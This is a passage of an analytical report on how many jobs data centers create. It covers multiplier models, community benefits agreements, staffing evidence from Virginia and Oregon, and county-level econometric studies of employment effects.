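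A basic input-output model also puts no limit on the supply of workers. If a project needs 100 electricians, the model treats them as available at the current wage and otherwise idle. That assumption is reasonable in a town with high unemployment, but it fits data center construction in 2026 poorly, because specialized workers are already overstretched and a new project may take electricians away from a hospital or a housing development.

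Together, these assumptions can greatly change the answer. Suppose the multiplier in the example is really 1.5, which gives 150 jobs, and half of those workers would have had similar jobs in the area anyway. The net gain is then 75 jobs, a quarter of the original 300 and fewer than the number of people working at the data center.

REMI PI+ exaggerates less than a basic model because it lets wages rise when workers are scarce and lets people move between states. The Chamber reports that its data center would keep about 750 additional people in the state's labor force. These are probably the workers who fill the 740 jobs in the model, so adding the two numbers would count the same gain twice. Because the numbers are so close, almost every job in the model seems to go, on balance, to someone who would otherwise have been out of the labor force or out of the state. That is possible over 20 years,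 but it is a generous assumption.

Data centers have high job multipliers partly because the jobs they support are divided by a small on-site staff. If 50 people work at the Chamber's site, 740 jobs implies a multiplier of almost 15. A 50 MW data center running at 80 percent load uses about 350,000 megawatt-hours a year, which costs $21 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its spending on electricity and maintenance does support work elsewhere, but the multiplier doesn't mean that hiring one more technician would create 14 other jobs.

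Studies also use "jobs" to mean different things. AGC cites an Ohio study of one "mid-sized" facility that found nearly 9,700 construction jobs. If those are job-years, the total is close to the Chamber's 10,400, but if they are jobs held at one time, it is almost twice the Chamber's 5,200. *The Economic Impacts of Data Center Development in Prince George's County* (2025), an IMPLAN study of a planned 300 MW site in Maryland, avoids some of this confusion by separating temporary construction work from ongoing jobs and breaking down secondary jobs by sector.

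None of these totals accounts for the nuisances a site brings. In slides from January, REMI (2026) itself lists truck traffic, constant noise from cooling equipment and diesel generators among communities' concerns.

Food & Water Watch, an environmental group critical of the industry, calls estimates of indirect jobs "often speculative". That is fair, but a rough estimate is still better than ignoring suppliers, as the senators' figure of one job per megawatt does. An input-output model can show where a project's money is likely to go, but not that the jobs would not have existed without the project. A better test is to look at what happened to employment in places that got data centers, as *New evidence on data center employment effects* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) and other studies have tried to do.

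### Bargaining for more than jobs

Researchers at Brookings Metro, the urban policy program of the Brookings Institution, come close to the senators' view of jobs. In *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity*, Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) argue that the standard deal produces short-term construction work and tax revenue but little lasting benefit beyond that. They cite 2017 data from the Chamber, which is on the industry's side, showing that benefits dropped substantially after construction. They also cite a table of input-output estimates from the researcher Michael Hicks that shows the same pattern. They make an exception for dense clusters such as Northern Virginia, where workers can move from one new site to the next and turn temporary jobs into something like a career.

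The senators' remedy centers on infrastructure costs and disclosure. Goetzel and colleagues instead want regions to use data centers to get things they could not easily buy, such as computing power for a local university, research partnerships or investment in local startups. In return, officials would offer faster permits and approvals.

The case for stricter deals depends on bargaining power. For years, towns competed for data centers, and officials afraid of missing out often took the first offer. Now the companies compete for large sites with good power connections, and local opposition has made approvals harder to get, so communities have more leverage than they did five years ago. Tech companies' recent promises to take fewer subsidies suggest that this leverage is real, at least for places with land and electricity the companies badly want. A town with an ordinary site and a weak grid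 connection has much less leverage.

The main example is southeastern Wisconsin. Alongside its data centers in Mount Pleasant, Microsoft helped open a laboratory in Milwaukee that had helped several dozen Wisconsin companies use AI by the fall of 2025. It is also working with a technical college on an academy to train more than 1,000 students in five years for data center work. The training is worth more if there are enough jobs for the graduates. At one worker per megawatt, 1,000 graduates could staff 1,000 MW of data centers, and Microsoft has announced 15 more data centers in Mount Pleasant, so many graduates may find work nearby. But Goetzel and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits did not come from an overall bargain, so the example is better evidence of what a company may be willing to provide than of what a town can get by negotiating.

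New Jersey offers better evidence of deliberate bargaining. A state law offers AI companies up to $250 million in tax incentives, which they can sell to other taxpayers, in return for investments of similar size in the state's tech sector. CoreWeave and the state's economic development authority together invested $20 million in startups there, though not as a direct result of that law. The law at least ties the subsidy to local investment, though companies might have made some of those investments anyway.

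The most ambitious proposal is a "community equity endowment". Developers and investors would put part of their ownership stakes into a fund, and if the project did well, the fund would pay some of the profits to residents or to projects they chose. This answers the complaint about jobs more directly than a training program does, because residents would benefit from a data center that employs hardly any of them. But the fund would pay nothing if the project failed, whereas property taxes are due either way, so a community that accepted shares in place of taxes would be taking a risk on the AI boom.

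So far, the concessions have often been small compared with the investments. Goetzel and colleagues cite Pennsylvania, where a $90 billion package of data center and grid projects came with $2 million from Anthropic for cybersecurity education and energy research. That is about 0.002 percent of the package, though Anthropic was only one of the companies involved.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and Goetzel has worked for an emerging hyperscaler that the article mentions directly or indirectly. Brookings discloses both facts and says that donors do not influence its findings. The article is unflattering about the industry's record on jobs, though its solutions involve many partnerships with tech companies.

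### Community benefits agreements

A community benefits agreement is a contract in which a developer promises specific benefits, such as money for schools or limits on noise, usually in connection with its project's approval. The Chamber accepts the idea. In its talking points, it tells allies to emphasize "enforceable community benefit agreements" when they meet elected officials, and Durbin (2026), a senior vice president there, wrote in March that growth brings the industry "a responsibility to the communities where data centers operate". Industry lobbyists and advocates of stricter deals therefore both accept this kind of contract, and disagree mainly about how much developers should promise.

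*A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares signed agreements between local governments and data center developers. The guide's text lists the number of agreements as ten, but its published description gives eight. The guide also covers 42 local ordinances, 12 state actions and the taxable value of data center property in six jurisdictions. The federation calls its analysis of the agreements the first of its kind, so local officials have had little guidance. Even officials with years of data center experience told the federation that they had learned about these agreements only in the past six months.

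Officials in places with agreements said that a contract supplements local law but cannot replace it. If the zoning code allows a data center beside a school, a contract with one developer won't stop the next developer from building there. An ordinance has to apply generally, so it cannot easily require one company to pay for a particular fire station. A community therefore needs both, and they have to be compatible.

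The federation's introduction does not list employment as a separate subject of its comparison, which covers the agreements' common requirements, the benefits to each side and the policies they include. That may be sensible, because if a 50 MW site will employ about 50 people regardless of the contract, a town has more to gain by negotiating over money, noise and water than by trying to raise the number to 60.

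A jobs clause could still help test the developer's promises. It would need to state the number of permanent jobs, the date by which they must exist, whether contractors count and what happens if the company falls short. For example, a developer that promises 50 permanent jobs and agrees to pay $100,000 a year for each one missing would owe the town $2 million a year if it employed only 30 people. A developer that believes its forecast should expect to pay little or nothing, so a refusal would give the town reason to doubt the forecast. The clause would also require the company to report its headcount, the figure the senators had trouble getting.

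Enforcement is the main uncertainty. Several people the federation interviewed knew of no data center that had shut down or been formally decommissioned, so nobody has really tested the promises about what happens when a company leaves. The agreements can also be hard to find. The federation had to file public records requests for some of them, so a town starting negotiations may not know what its neighbor got from the same company.

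## How many people work at a data center once it is running

The senators' report uses a ratio of one permanent job per megawatt. That is about right for data center companies' direct employees at the sites running today, but too low for everyone who works there, because contractors make up about half the workforce. The ratio is probably much too high for the largest campuses now under construction.

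### Who works on site

*Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by the state legislature's audit commission (JLARC), reports that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center building has about 50 full-time workers. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution centers. The estimate of 50 came from several data center representatives, who had no obvious reason to understate it.

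About half of the 50 work for the data center company or, in a colocation site, for its tenants. They include facility managers, engineers, maintenance staff and the data technicians who replace failed drives and servers. The other half work at the site full time for contractors. Most are electricians, pipefitters and security guards, and there are usually cleaners too. The power and cooling systems have hundreds of parts that wear out, and companies typically replace the computers every five years, so the site needs skilled tradespeople long after it opens.

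Much of the staffing is for posts that must be covered around the clock. A guard post needs cover for 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for holidays and sick leave. A control room with one person on duty needs another five. These jobs exist whether the site draws 20 MW or 200 MW. A second building on the same campus can share the first one's gate, control room and managers, so it adds fewer jobs than the first.

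A company could therefore truthfully report either 25 or 50 permanent jobs at JLARC's typical building, depending on whether it included contractors. The gap can be wider at a colocation site, where the owner may have a small staff while the tenants' own technicians maintain the tenants' machines. The AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*, a guide by critics of the industry, recommends that local governments require annual reports with separate counts of full-time employees, subcontractors and temporary workers. That would remove most of the ambiguity at little cost to the companies.

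Economic models often classify a contract security guard's job as "indirect," even if the guard works at the data center every day.

### What Virginia's count implies

JLARC's staff estimated that Virginia's data centers had over 8,000 full-time workers, including contractors, in fiscal year 2023. The state's roughly 340 data centers need about 5 gigawatts of power, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' summary, *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*. Those figures work out to about 1.6 workers per megawatt.

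Economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center, whom JLARC hired to model the industry, put the number of direct employees alone at 4,400, or 0.9 per megawatt, which is very close to the ratio the companies gave the senators. InternetUA described that ratio as a data center's permanent staff, and some of the companies may have left out contractors. If they all did, the senators' figure omits nearly half of the people with steady work at an ordinary site.

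Both Virginia ratios are probably a little low, because the power figure is more recent than the job counts and the industry was growing quickly. JLARC found that data centers added more than 800 full-time jobs in fiscal year 2023.

The average pay across employees and contractors was about $100,000 a year, though pay varied by role and region. These are good jobs, which is consistent with the senators' complaint about how many there are.

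### The Oregon study

In newer evidence from Oregon, *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026) describes the industry's direct operating employment as "relatively limited". Wirkkala and colleagues used confidential employment records, data on individual facilities and economic modeling, and did not assess whether data centers are good for the state. They published the final report in September for the consulting firm ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia, with funding from the Lemelson Foundation.

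*Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry*, a July presentation to a state advisory committee (Wirkkala and Ferreira, 2026), gave a preliminary estimate that 2,630 people worked in data center operations in 2024. The estimate is based mainly on the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which draws on the payroll reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. Wirkkala and Ferreira used other methods to check whether the result was plausible.

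The payroll records have no separate category for data centers. Most data center workers fall under data processing, computer system design or telecommunications, and all three industries include companies that don't run a data center. Wirkkala and Ferreira counted only the operators' on-site employees, leaving out corporate staff, temporary construction workers and contractors.

Oregon's 111 operating data centers averaged about 24 employees each. The 70 in Eastern Oregon, which include all of the state's hyperscale sites, averaged about 32, and the 41 in the west averaged 10. These averages support the AI Now Institute's claim that a facility can run with "only a few dozen employees," as long as contractors are not counted.

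Oregon's data centers have one employee for every 8,400 square feet, and the typical Virginia building in JLARC's study has one for every 10,000. Weldon Cooper economists worked on both studies, but the Oregon figure came from payroll records and the Virginia figure from company representatives, so the similarity of the two figures makes both more believable.

Comparing employment with power is less exact. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that Oregon's data centers used 14.0 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 1,600 MW, or 1.6 employees per megawatt used. The number of employees per megawatt of capacity must be lower, about 1.2 if the sites averaged 70 percent of capacity. If there were also as many contractors as employees, as in Virginia, the total would be 2.3 workers per megawatt of capacity.

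New sites may employ fewer people per megawatt. Wirkkala and Ferreira project that a future 50 MW hyperscale site would support 209 operating jobs across the state, including jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by workers' spending. Today the statewide total is about four times the number of direct employees. If the same ratio holds for the new site, it would have about 53 employees, or about one per megawatt. A future 30 MW wholesale site, which leases large blocks of space to major tenants, would support only 46 jobs in total. At the same ratio, about 12 of those would be direct employees, or 0.4 per megawatt. The Chamber of Commerce's figure of 740 jobs for a 50 MW site looks high compared with either estimate.

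Labor income in the Oregon study was $622 million, or about $236,000 for each of the 2,630 employees. That is more than twice JLARC's average and nearly three times the average technician's salary in the Chamber's talking points. The figure is high partly because labor income includes benefits and the employee count leaves out contractors such as guards and cleaners, who generally earn less. Bonuses and company stock may also raise it.

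Even so, data centers provide a substantial share of jobs or wages in a few places. Data center operations account for 0.2 percent of jobs statewide in Oregon, but 1.2 percent of jobs and 4.6 percent of wages in the eastern part of the state. Food manufacturing there employs twice as many people but pays half as much in total wages. Data centers provide about 15 percent of employment in rural Morrow County, which has a small population and many data center buildings, each with a few dozen jobs.

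### Why other counts are several times higher

For the same state and year, PwC counted 15,450 direct jobs, about six times as many as the Oregon study. The Data Center Coalition, which commissioned PwC's study, told Oregon legislators there were 9,310 direct jobs in 2023, while PwC counted 15,230 for that year.

Official figures can also be high. Axios' *Data center employment booming in Oregon* (2025) reported more than 8,000 jobs in 2024, using Census Bureau figures. In *State and Local Incentives*, state economic development officials Albertine and Held (2026) put direct employment at 7,600 in 2025, with average pay of $213,000.

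The most likely reason these counts are so high is that they include much or all of an industry category, as PwC's national total probably does. PwC's number for Oregon would mean an average of 139 people in each of the state's 111 data centers, or nearly ten per megawatt of power used, which is far more than any of the evidence from actual buildings shows.

Virginia has the same problem on a smaller scale. George Mason University (2022) put data center employment there at over 13,000. It also counted 47 announcements of new or expanded facilities since 2013, which promised 2,234 jobs in total, or about 48 each. That is close to the 50 workers in JLARC's typical building. A 2024 study by Mangum Economics for a regional technology association found about 12,140 operating jobs in 2023, according to Jotup's *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*, a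 repost of the press release. Mangum's figure is about 50% higher than JLARC's, but its count of construction jobs, 14,240, is about half of JLARC's.

The national estimates are even further apart. Digital Realty told the senators that the industry directly employed more than 600,000 people in 2023. Food & Water Watch's *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) estimates that as few as 23,000 people had permanent jobs at US data centers in 2024. With national capacity at around 25,000 MW, that works out to 24 workers per megawatt by the first estimate and 0.9 by the second.

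Food & Water Watch based its estimate on Virginia, so it is not independent support for the senators' ratio. The estimate probably leaves out contractors, because applying Virginia's ratio for direct employees to the whole country gives about 22,000. Including contractors gives about 40,000, which is likely a better estimate of how many people work in the buildings. The true number could be higher because small, older sites tend to need more staff per unit of power, but 600,000 is clearly not a count of those workers.

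### Individual sites and the limits of the ratio

State averages hide large differences between sites, and reliable figures for single sites are scarce, partly because companies decline to give them. Meta's data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, which broke ground in 2017, is one of the better-documented cases. It has created more than 300 operations jobs, according to a caption in Bahar and Wright's article in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*.

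Cascade Business News' *Data Centers & Central Oregon* reports 600 permanent positions at the two hyperscale data centers in Prineville, Oregon, which belong to Apple and Meta. A memo from Morrow County, also in Oregon, projects about 120 jobs at a proposed development, including maintenance and security.

| Site | Capacity | Investment | Construction jobs | Permanent jobs | Permanent jobs per MW |
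|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | not given | over $2.5 billion (actual) | over 1,300 at peak (actual) | over 300 (actual) | unknown |
| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 4,500 MW (planned) | $50 billion (planned) | 5,000 at peak (promised) | 500 or more (promised) | about 0.1 |
| Apple and Meta, Prineville, Oregon (two sites) | not given | not given | hundreds per project (actual) | 600 (actual) | unknown |
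| Proposed development, Morrow County, Oregon | not given | not given | 2,500 full-time equivalents over two years (promised) | about 120 (promised) | unknown |

The Sarpy County site would need to draw about 300 MW to fit the senators' ratio, and without a capacity figure it is impossible to say whether it does. Its 300 jobs are well above the 100 to 150 that the Chamber calls typical for a hyperscale campus. Prineville's average is similar, at 300 per site. An official who was promised "a few hundred" jobs at a large, mature campus would not necessarily have been misled.

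The senators' ratio implies 4,500 permanent jobs at Meta's data center in Richland Parish, but Meta promised 500 or more when it announced the project in December 2024, or about one job for every nine megawatts.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta, because the original project was smaller. Meta announced a $10 billion investment and soon afterward gave the project's capacity as about 2,000 MW, which works out to one promised job for every four megawatts. If staffing grew in proportion to power, the larger campus would employ about 1,100 people, a quarter of what the senators' ratio implies. Meta promised "500 or more" jobs, so it could employ more than 500 people, but it would need nine times that many to reach one per megawatt at the larger campus.

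The ratio therefore seems to predict too many jobs at gigawatt scale. Skinner (2026) reports in *How many jobs do data centers create?* that large hyperscale sites often employ dozens to a few hundred people, and Bahar and Wright found that large projects often promise numbers in the same range. If even very large sites seldom have more than a few hundred workers, the number of workers per megawatt has to fall as sites grow.

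In a hypothetical example, a campus needs 40 people to cover the gates, control room and management, plus one more for every 5 MW. A 10 MW campus would employ 42 people, or about four per megawatt. A 100 MW campus would employ 60, and a 1,000 MW campus would employ 240, or about one for every four megawatts. One company could therefore accurately report several jobs per megawatt at a small site while another accurately reported far fewer at a large one.

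Newer chips reduce the number of workers per megawatt because a technician's workload depends more on the number of machines than on the electricity each one uses. If a company replaces the servers in a 30 MW building with AI machines that draw 100 MW, a staff of 50 goes from 1.7 workers per megawatt to 0.5 without anyone losing a job. AI machines may break down more often, and their liquid cooling needs its own maintenance, so staffing could rise somewhat, but it would have to more than triple to keep the old ratio.

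This error is awkward for the senators, but it does not help the companies. The senators' ratio implies far more permanent jobs at the biggest AI projects than the developers promise. A better rule would be a few dozen workers for a single building and a few hundred for a large campus, including contractors, with a specific count from the developer wherever possible.

### Counting construction work fairly

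Critics often compare a developer's construction workforce with its permanent staff. Skinner reports that some sites employ fewer than 10 percent as many people after opening as during construction. Slides by the State of Oregon (2026) list 6,000 construction jobs and 300 operating jobs, or 5 percent as many, at a site built by Crusoe Energy. The percentage was higher in Sarpy County, at about 23 percent.

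These percentages compare short-term construction jobs with long-term operating jobs, and the construction figure is usually the peak number of workers on site. Job-years are a fairer measure. If 1,500 people build a data center over two years and 100 people then run it for 30 years, each group provides 3,000 job-years, so counting only the permanent jobs would leave out half of the work.

Peak headcount overstates how much work construction provides, because a site needs few people while the land is being cleared and few again when the last equipment is installed. JLARC reports that about 1,500 workers are on site at the height of construction and that a single building takes 12 to 18 months. If the workforce averaged half its peak over 18 months, it would provide 1,125 job-years. The building's 50 permanent workers would match that in 22 and a half years. Construction and operation may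 therefore provide similar amounts of work over the life of a building, even though the peak construction workforce is 30 times the size of the permanent staff.

Developers' forecasts often leave out the information needed for this calculation. The Morrow County memo estimates 2,500 direct full-time equivalent jobs "over the construction period" of two years, but does not specify whether that means 2,500 job-years in total or 2,500 jobs in each year. The 120 permanent workers would take 21 years to match the construction work in the first case and 42 in the second, a difference large enough to change how a county sees the project.

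Construction pay is also good. JLARC found that electricians in Virginia start at about $24 an hour (roughly $50,000 a year before overtime) and can make about $56 an hour (roughly $116,000 a year) once fully trained. Many of the jobs do not require a college degree. In Morrow County, projected pay averaged over $62,000, 40 percent more than the median for residents who work full time all year. A worker can be better off with a temporary job at that wage than with a permanent warehouse job.

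### Whether construction workers are local and stay employed

A county gains less if most of the workers come from elsewhere. These workers rent rooms and buy meals while they are there, but they take much of their pay home. JLARC concluded that most construction spending probably stays in Virginia, because much of it goes to Virginia-based firms, but this does not show how many workers live in the host county.

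The share of construction workers hired locally must depend heavily on the size of the place. Northern Virginia has a large construction industry. Richland Parish has only about 20,000 residents, including children and retirees, so it could not supply most of a peak workforce of 5,000. Even if a developer required contractors to hire locally, they could not find thousands of trained electricians and pipefitters there. Local training helps more if it starts years before construction.

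Temporary jobs can become steady work when one project follows another, as Goetzel and colleagues noted of Northern Virginia. George Mason University found that new data centers and expansions there kept specialized contractors continuously employed. An electrical workers' union there told JLARC that its apprenticeship program had grown from 300 people per course to 500 because of data centers. Many workers could stay in the state when a project ended. Even a single campus can provide some steady work, since it may take five years or more to complete.

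In growing markets, construction can employ more people in a given year than operations. JLARC's economists estimated that data centers supported about 28,000 construction workers a year in Virginia, more than three times the state's permanent data center workforce. In Oregon, Wirkkala and Ferreira put direct employment at 3,900 a year in the construction phase and 2,630 in operations. The 3,900 jobs probably include some in server manufacturing, which accounts for about a third of the total impact in their model. That would help explain why labor income averages about $250,000 for each of those jobs, far more than building workers usually earn.

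All this work depends on continued growth, as JLARC acknowledged. If each building takes 18 months, an area has to start a new one every 18 months to keep a crew of 1,500 busy. After 15 years, it would have ten data centers and about 500 permanent workers, or fewer if the buildings shared staff. If construction then stopped, the 1,500 construction workers would need to find other work.

Growth can also shift to another part of a state. Eastern Oregon has most of the state's data centers, but planned projects would expand the industry's building space there by only 12 percent over the next five years, compared with 80 percent in western Oregon. Construction work may look continuous statewide, but an electrician who learned the trade on data centers in Morrow County may have to cross the state for the next job.

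## Whether employment rises in counties that get data centers

Headcounts at data centers leave out people hired elsewhere because of them, so several groups of economists have used employment records to check whether counties gained jobs overall after a data center opened. Their estimates range from no measurable gain to several thousand jobs per county, and the smaller estimates are more believable. In May 2026, Bahar and Wright estimated that the median county gained about 4,400 jobs. Their latest estimate for a typical county is 100 to 200 jobs, though it seems to cover fewer industries.

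### Why data center counties were already growing faster

Comparing employment in counties that have data centers with employment in counties that don't gives the wrong answer because of how companies choose sites. They need a large power supply, fiber-optic lines and land they can get permission to build on, and some also need a lot of water. Places with all of these tend to have healthy economies already. Bahar and Wright found that private employment grew 13.6 percent from 2003 to 2007 in counties that later got their first large data center, but only 7.8 percent in other counties.

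Suppose two counties each have 50,000 private jobs. One grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. A data center opens in the faster-growing county and employs nobody. Six years later that county has about 3,400 more jobs than the other. Someone who simply compared the two counties would attribute all of those jobs to the data center, an error economists call selection bias.

Using a standard regression that ignored these earlier trends, Bahar and Wright estimated that private employment rose 15 percent. Their preferred method gave an estimate of between 4 and 5 percent, so they wrote that naive comparisons overstate the effect by a factor of three. Their latest summary repeats the warning but doesn't say how large the overstatement is.

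### The synthetic control method

In their May paper, Bahar and Wright preferred synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for each county that got a data center. They assembled records of about 770 data centers and found 93 counties that got their first large one (over 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024, and about 3,000 that never had one.

For each of the 93 counties, Bahar and Wright took the 200 comparison counties closest to it in employment and looked for a weighted mix that had followed the same path before the data center opened. The mix might be 50 percent one county, 30 percent another and 20 percent a third, and none of them has to be a good match on its own. The estimated effect in year *t* is *Y*ₜ − Σ *w*ⱼ*Y*ⱼₜ, where *Y*ₜ is the logarithm of employment in the real county, *Y*ⱼₜ is the logarithm of employment in comparison county *j*, and the weights *w*ⱼ add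 up to one. Because the formula uses logarithms, the effect can be converted to a percentage.

The study left out places that already had large data centers before 2008, such as Northern Virginia and the Chicago area. That was sensible because nowhere else is much like them, but it means the results apply only to places that had no large data centers before then.

Nobody keeps a full list of opening dates, so for most sites Bahar and Wright used the date the building first appeared on OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-edited map. They could check 11 of these dates against Texas state records, and nine were within two years of the recorded date. Moving every opening one or two years earlier changed the employment result only slightly.

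A more serious flaw is that employment grew more slowly in the stand-ins than in the data center counties. It rose 10.3 percent on average from 2003 to 2007, 3.3 points less than in the data center counties. If a difference like that had continued, it would have opened a gap of about 4.5 percent in six years, as large as the whole estimated effect. The real problem is probably smaller, because the method matched each county on the five years before its own data center opened, when the two followed similar paths, but even a small error matters when the estimated effect is only 4 percent.

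### The May 2026 results

Six years after a county's first large data center opened, private employment was 4.2 percent higher than in the comparison counties. Estimates from two other methods were slightly above 5 percent. Employment was up 11 percent in construction and 17 percent in professional services. Pay rose by about 3 percent overall, with similar gains for new hires and for people who stayed in their jobs.

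Employment in the information sector, which includes publishing, film and telecommunications as well as data centers, rose by 22 percent. Bahar and Wright called this "the least settled of our findings" and left open how much of the increase the data centers caused, because hyperscale companies may pick places where technology employment was going to grow anyway.

The total employment result also has problems. To check it, Bahar and Wright gave fake opening dates to 300 counties that never had a large data center. About 63 percent of these counties ended up at least as far above or below their stand-ins as the real data center counties did on average. This is a harsh test, because employment in one county varies much more than the average of 90 counties. But it does show that the average is a poor forecast for any single county, where the likely range ran from a loss of 9 percent to a gain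 of 19 percent.

Counties with more data centers also did not gain more jobs. Job gains were 5.8 percent in counties with one large facility but only 2.5 percent in those with two or more. Estimates from another method were 4 to 5 percent regardless of the number of facilities. If data centers were creating thousands of jobs, the counties with the most data centers should generally have gained the most.

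### From 100 workers on site to 2,000 jobs in the county

In a county with 50,000 private jobs, a gain of 4 to 5 percent is 2,000 to 2,500 jobs. To produce that gain, a data center with 100 people on site would need to support around 20 jobs elsewhere for each of its own workers.

Part of the gap exists because many of these counties got several data centers. The median county with only hyperscale sites had four large facilities, and Bahar and Wright estimated that it gained about 1,640 jobs. They had no actual headcounts, so they assumed 125 workers at each facility, or 500 in total. That implies 2.3 jobs elsewhere in the county for each one on site, which is normal for a high-tech employer. With 50 workers per building, the figure Virginia's audit commission reported, the ratio would be about seven to one.

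The industry breakdown raises more doubts about the gain. In the average data center county, about 6 percent of private jobs were in construction, 5 percent in professional services and 2.4 percent in information. For the 50,000-job county, the May results would mean about 330 extra jobs in construction, 430 in professional services and 270 in information, or roughly 1,000 in total. At least another 1,000 would have to come from shops, hospitals, factories and other businesses with no direct link to a data center.

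Workers' spending could account for some of those jobs, and tax revenue for fewer, since the teachers and police officers it pays for are not private employees. But a study from the MIT Center for Real Estate found little effect on retail and restaurants, where workers' spending should show up first. Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, reports that the study covered 1,584 data centers that opened between 2000 and 2023. It linked them to about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt after three to five years, mostly in warehousing, transportation, and professional and technical services.

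The MIT figure is much more plausible. At that ratio, a 100 MW data center would add about 274 jobs. The evidence from Virginia and Oregon suggests that 160 to 230 people would work at a site that size, which leaves 44 to 114 jobs elsewhere. A county would need about 730 MW of data centers to gain 2,000 jobs at the MIT ratio.

The likeliest explanation for much of the 4 to 5 percent gain is that these counties would have outgrown their stand-ins anyway.

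### What Bahar and Wright changed

Bahar and Wright have since doubled their sample and chosen a better comparison group. They added 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled, and now compare places where a data center was built with places where one was only planned. Both groups had passed the companies' screening for power, land and fiber, so they should be more alike than counties with data centers and a mix of counties that no company had chosen.

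| | May 2026 version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | about 770 | about 1,500 |
| Compared with | weighted mixes of counties that never had a large one | places where a planned data center was canceled |
| Total private employment | up 4–5% | no figure given |
| Construction employment | up 11% | no figure given |
| Technology-related employment | information sector up 22% | data processing up 56%, telecommunications up 43% |
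| Pay | up 3–4% | unchanged |
| Home prices | up about 2%, not statistically significant | up 2–5% |
| Extra jobs in a typical county | about 4,400 | roughly 100–200 |

The new percentages sound larger than the old ones because they apply to much smaller industries. If a rise of about half in data processing and telecommunications employment came to 100 to 200 jobs, the two industries together had only 200 to 400 jobs before.

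The two job totals are not directly comparable because the 4,400 covered every private employer, while the new figure seems to cover only data processing and telecommunications. A fairer comparison is with the 500 information-sector jobs in the May version, and the new figure is at least 60 percent lower. The latest summary does not repeat the 4 to 5 percent gain in total employment, and the earlier employment and wage findings have changed, according to an editor's note. The 4 to 5 percent figure can therefore no longer be cited as Bahar and Wright's estimate.

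A gain of 100 to 200 jobs is about what one would expect from the data centers' own staff and perhaps a few suppliers, which suggests there was little or no wider technology boom.

The canceled projects are also an imperfect comparison. There are only 52 of them, and the reasons they were canceled may bias the result. The comparison would overstate data centers' effect on employment if companies pulled out because the local economy was weakening, and understate it if they pulled out because a booming area had no spare electricity.

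### Which industries grow near hyperscale sites

In the latest summary, the two main kinds of data center, hyperscale and colocation, still differ. Data processing grows around both, but telecommunications grows only around hyperscale sites. Bahar and Wright's explanation is that hyperscale sites need high-capacity fiber connections and network operations centers, while a colocation site's tenants may have no other presence in the area.

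*What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (Bahar and Wright 2026), an addendum to the May paper, uses online job advertisements to examine who was hiring nearby. It compares advertisements close to each of 99 hyperscale data centers that opened between 2014 and 2024 with those 25 to 50 kilometers away, before and after the site opened. It excludes the hyperscale companies' own advertisements.

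Job openings at other data center and cloud companies nearly tripled within 5 kilometers. Streaming and media companies advertised 133 percent more jobs 5 to 10 kilometers away, and web search and information companies advertised 59 percent more 10 to 25 kilometers away. In Bahar and Wright's interpretation, the companies that most need a fast connection settle closest.

The full results are less consistent. Media companies advertised 27 percent fewer jobs within 5 kilometers, and web search companies advertised 41 percent fewer at 5 to 10 kilometers. Each of the three increases comes from 20 sites or fewer. Seven groups of companies at three distances make 21 comparisons, so a few striking results would probably appear by chance.

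The result for other data center companies is the most convincing, because it is the largest and these companies have an obvious reason to locate near each other. But it offers little reassurance to a town that wants more jobs, since it means data centers attract other data centers.

### Fiber routes, foreign demand and local prices

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) took a different approach to selection bias in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*. They looked for an instrument, something that makes a county more likely to get data centers but doesn't otherwise affect its employment. If counties that the instrument makes more likely to get data centers also gain more jobs, data centers are the likely cause.

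Their May version used two instruments. The first combined a county's distance from the nearest junction in the long-distance fiber network with data center revenue growth in China. The second combined a county's share of the nation's urban college population in 1980 with revenue growth in the rest of the world outside the United States. Foreign revenue stands in for worldwide demand, which no single American county could have caused.

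The study measured changes in about 3,100 counties from 1995 to each of 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020. By 2020, each 2.7-fold increase in data center revenue (one unit on a natural log scale) raised total employment by 3.9 percent and data-processing employment by about 29 percent. The effect on construction employment was much larger in 2005 and 2010 than later, which makes sense because construction work ends when a building opens.

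These figures are hard to turn into jobs per data center because most counties started with no data center revenue. Alvarez and colleagues also estimated the effect of having any data center, which works out to about 19 percent more employment, or roughly 9,600 more jobs in a county that had 50,000 jobs. That is larger than the 15 percent Bahar and Wright got from the simple comparison they rejected, which suggests that the instruments did not remove the bias.

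The 1980 college population is the most likely problem, because cities with many graduates have grown faster since then for many reasons unrelated to data centers. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the employment estimate also fell from 3.9 to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically different from zero.

Alvarez and colleagues have since replaced both instruments. The new one combines terrain that made long fiber routes cheap to build with the points where a data center can connect to them. It passes the right test, since it does not systematically predict how counties were doing before the modern expansion of data centers. They still find gains in employment, construction, pay and the number of businesses. That makes a positive effect more likely, but it doesn't show that the earlier estimates were the right size.

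In the May version, the same one-unit increase added 17.7 percentage points to house price growth between 1995 and 2020, when prices in the average county rose by 109 percent. Most of that effect remained in the comparison within states. Higher prices help homeowners and hurt renters and buyers, including those who will never work at a data center.

Electricity prices also rose, probably by about 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 8 to 9 percent of the 2020 price. The paper labels the increase as about 0.9 percent, but on that scale the average county's price rose by only 3.8 percent in 25 years, while the actual US average rose by more than half, from about 7 cents per kilowatt-hour to 10.6. The paper's figures make sense if they are in dollars.

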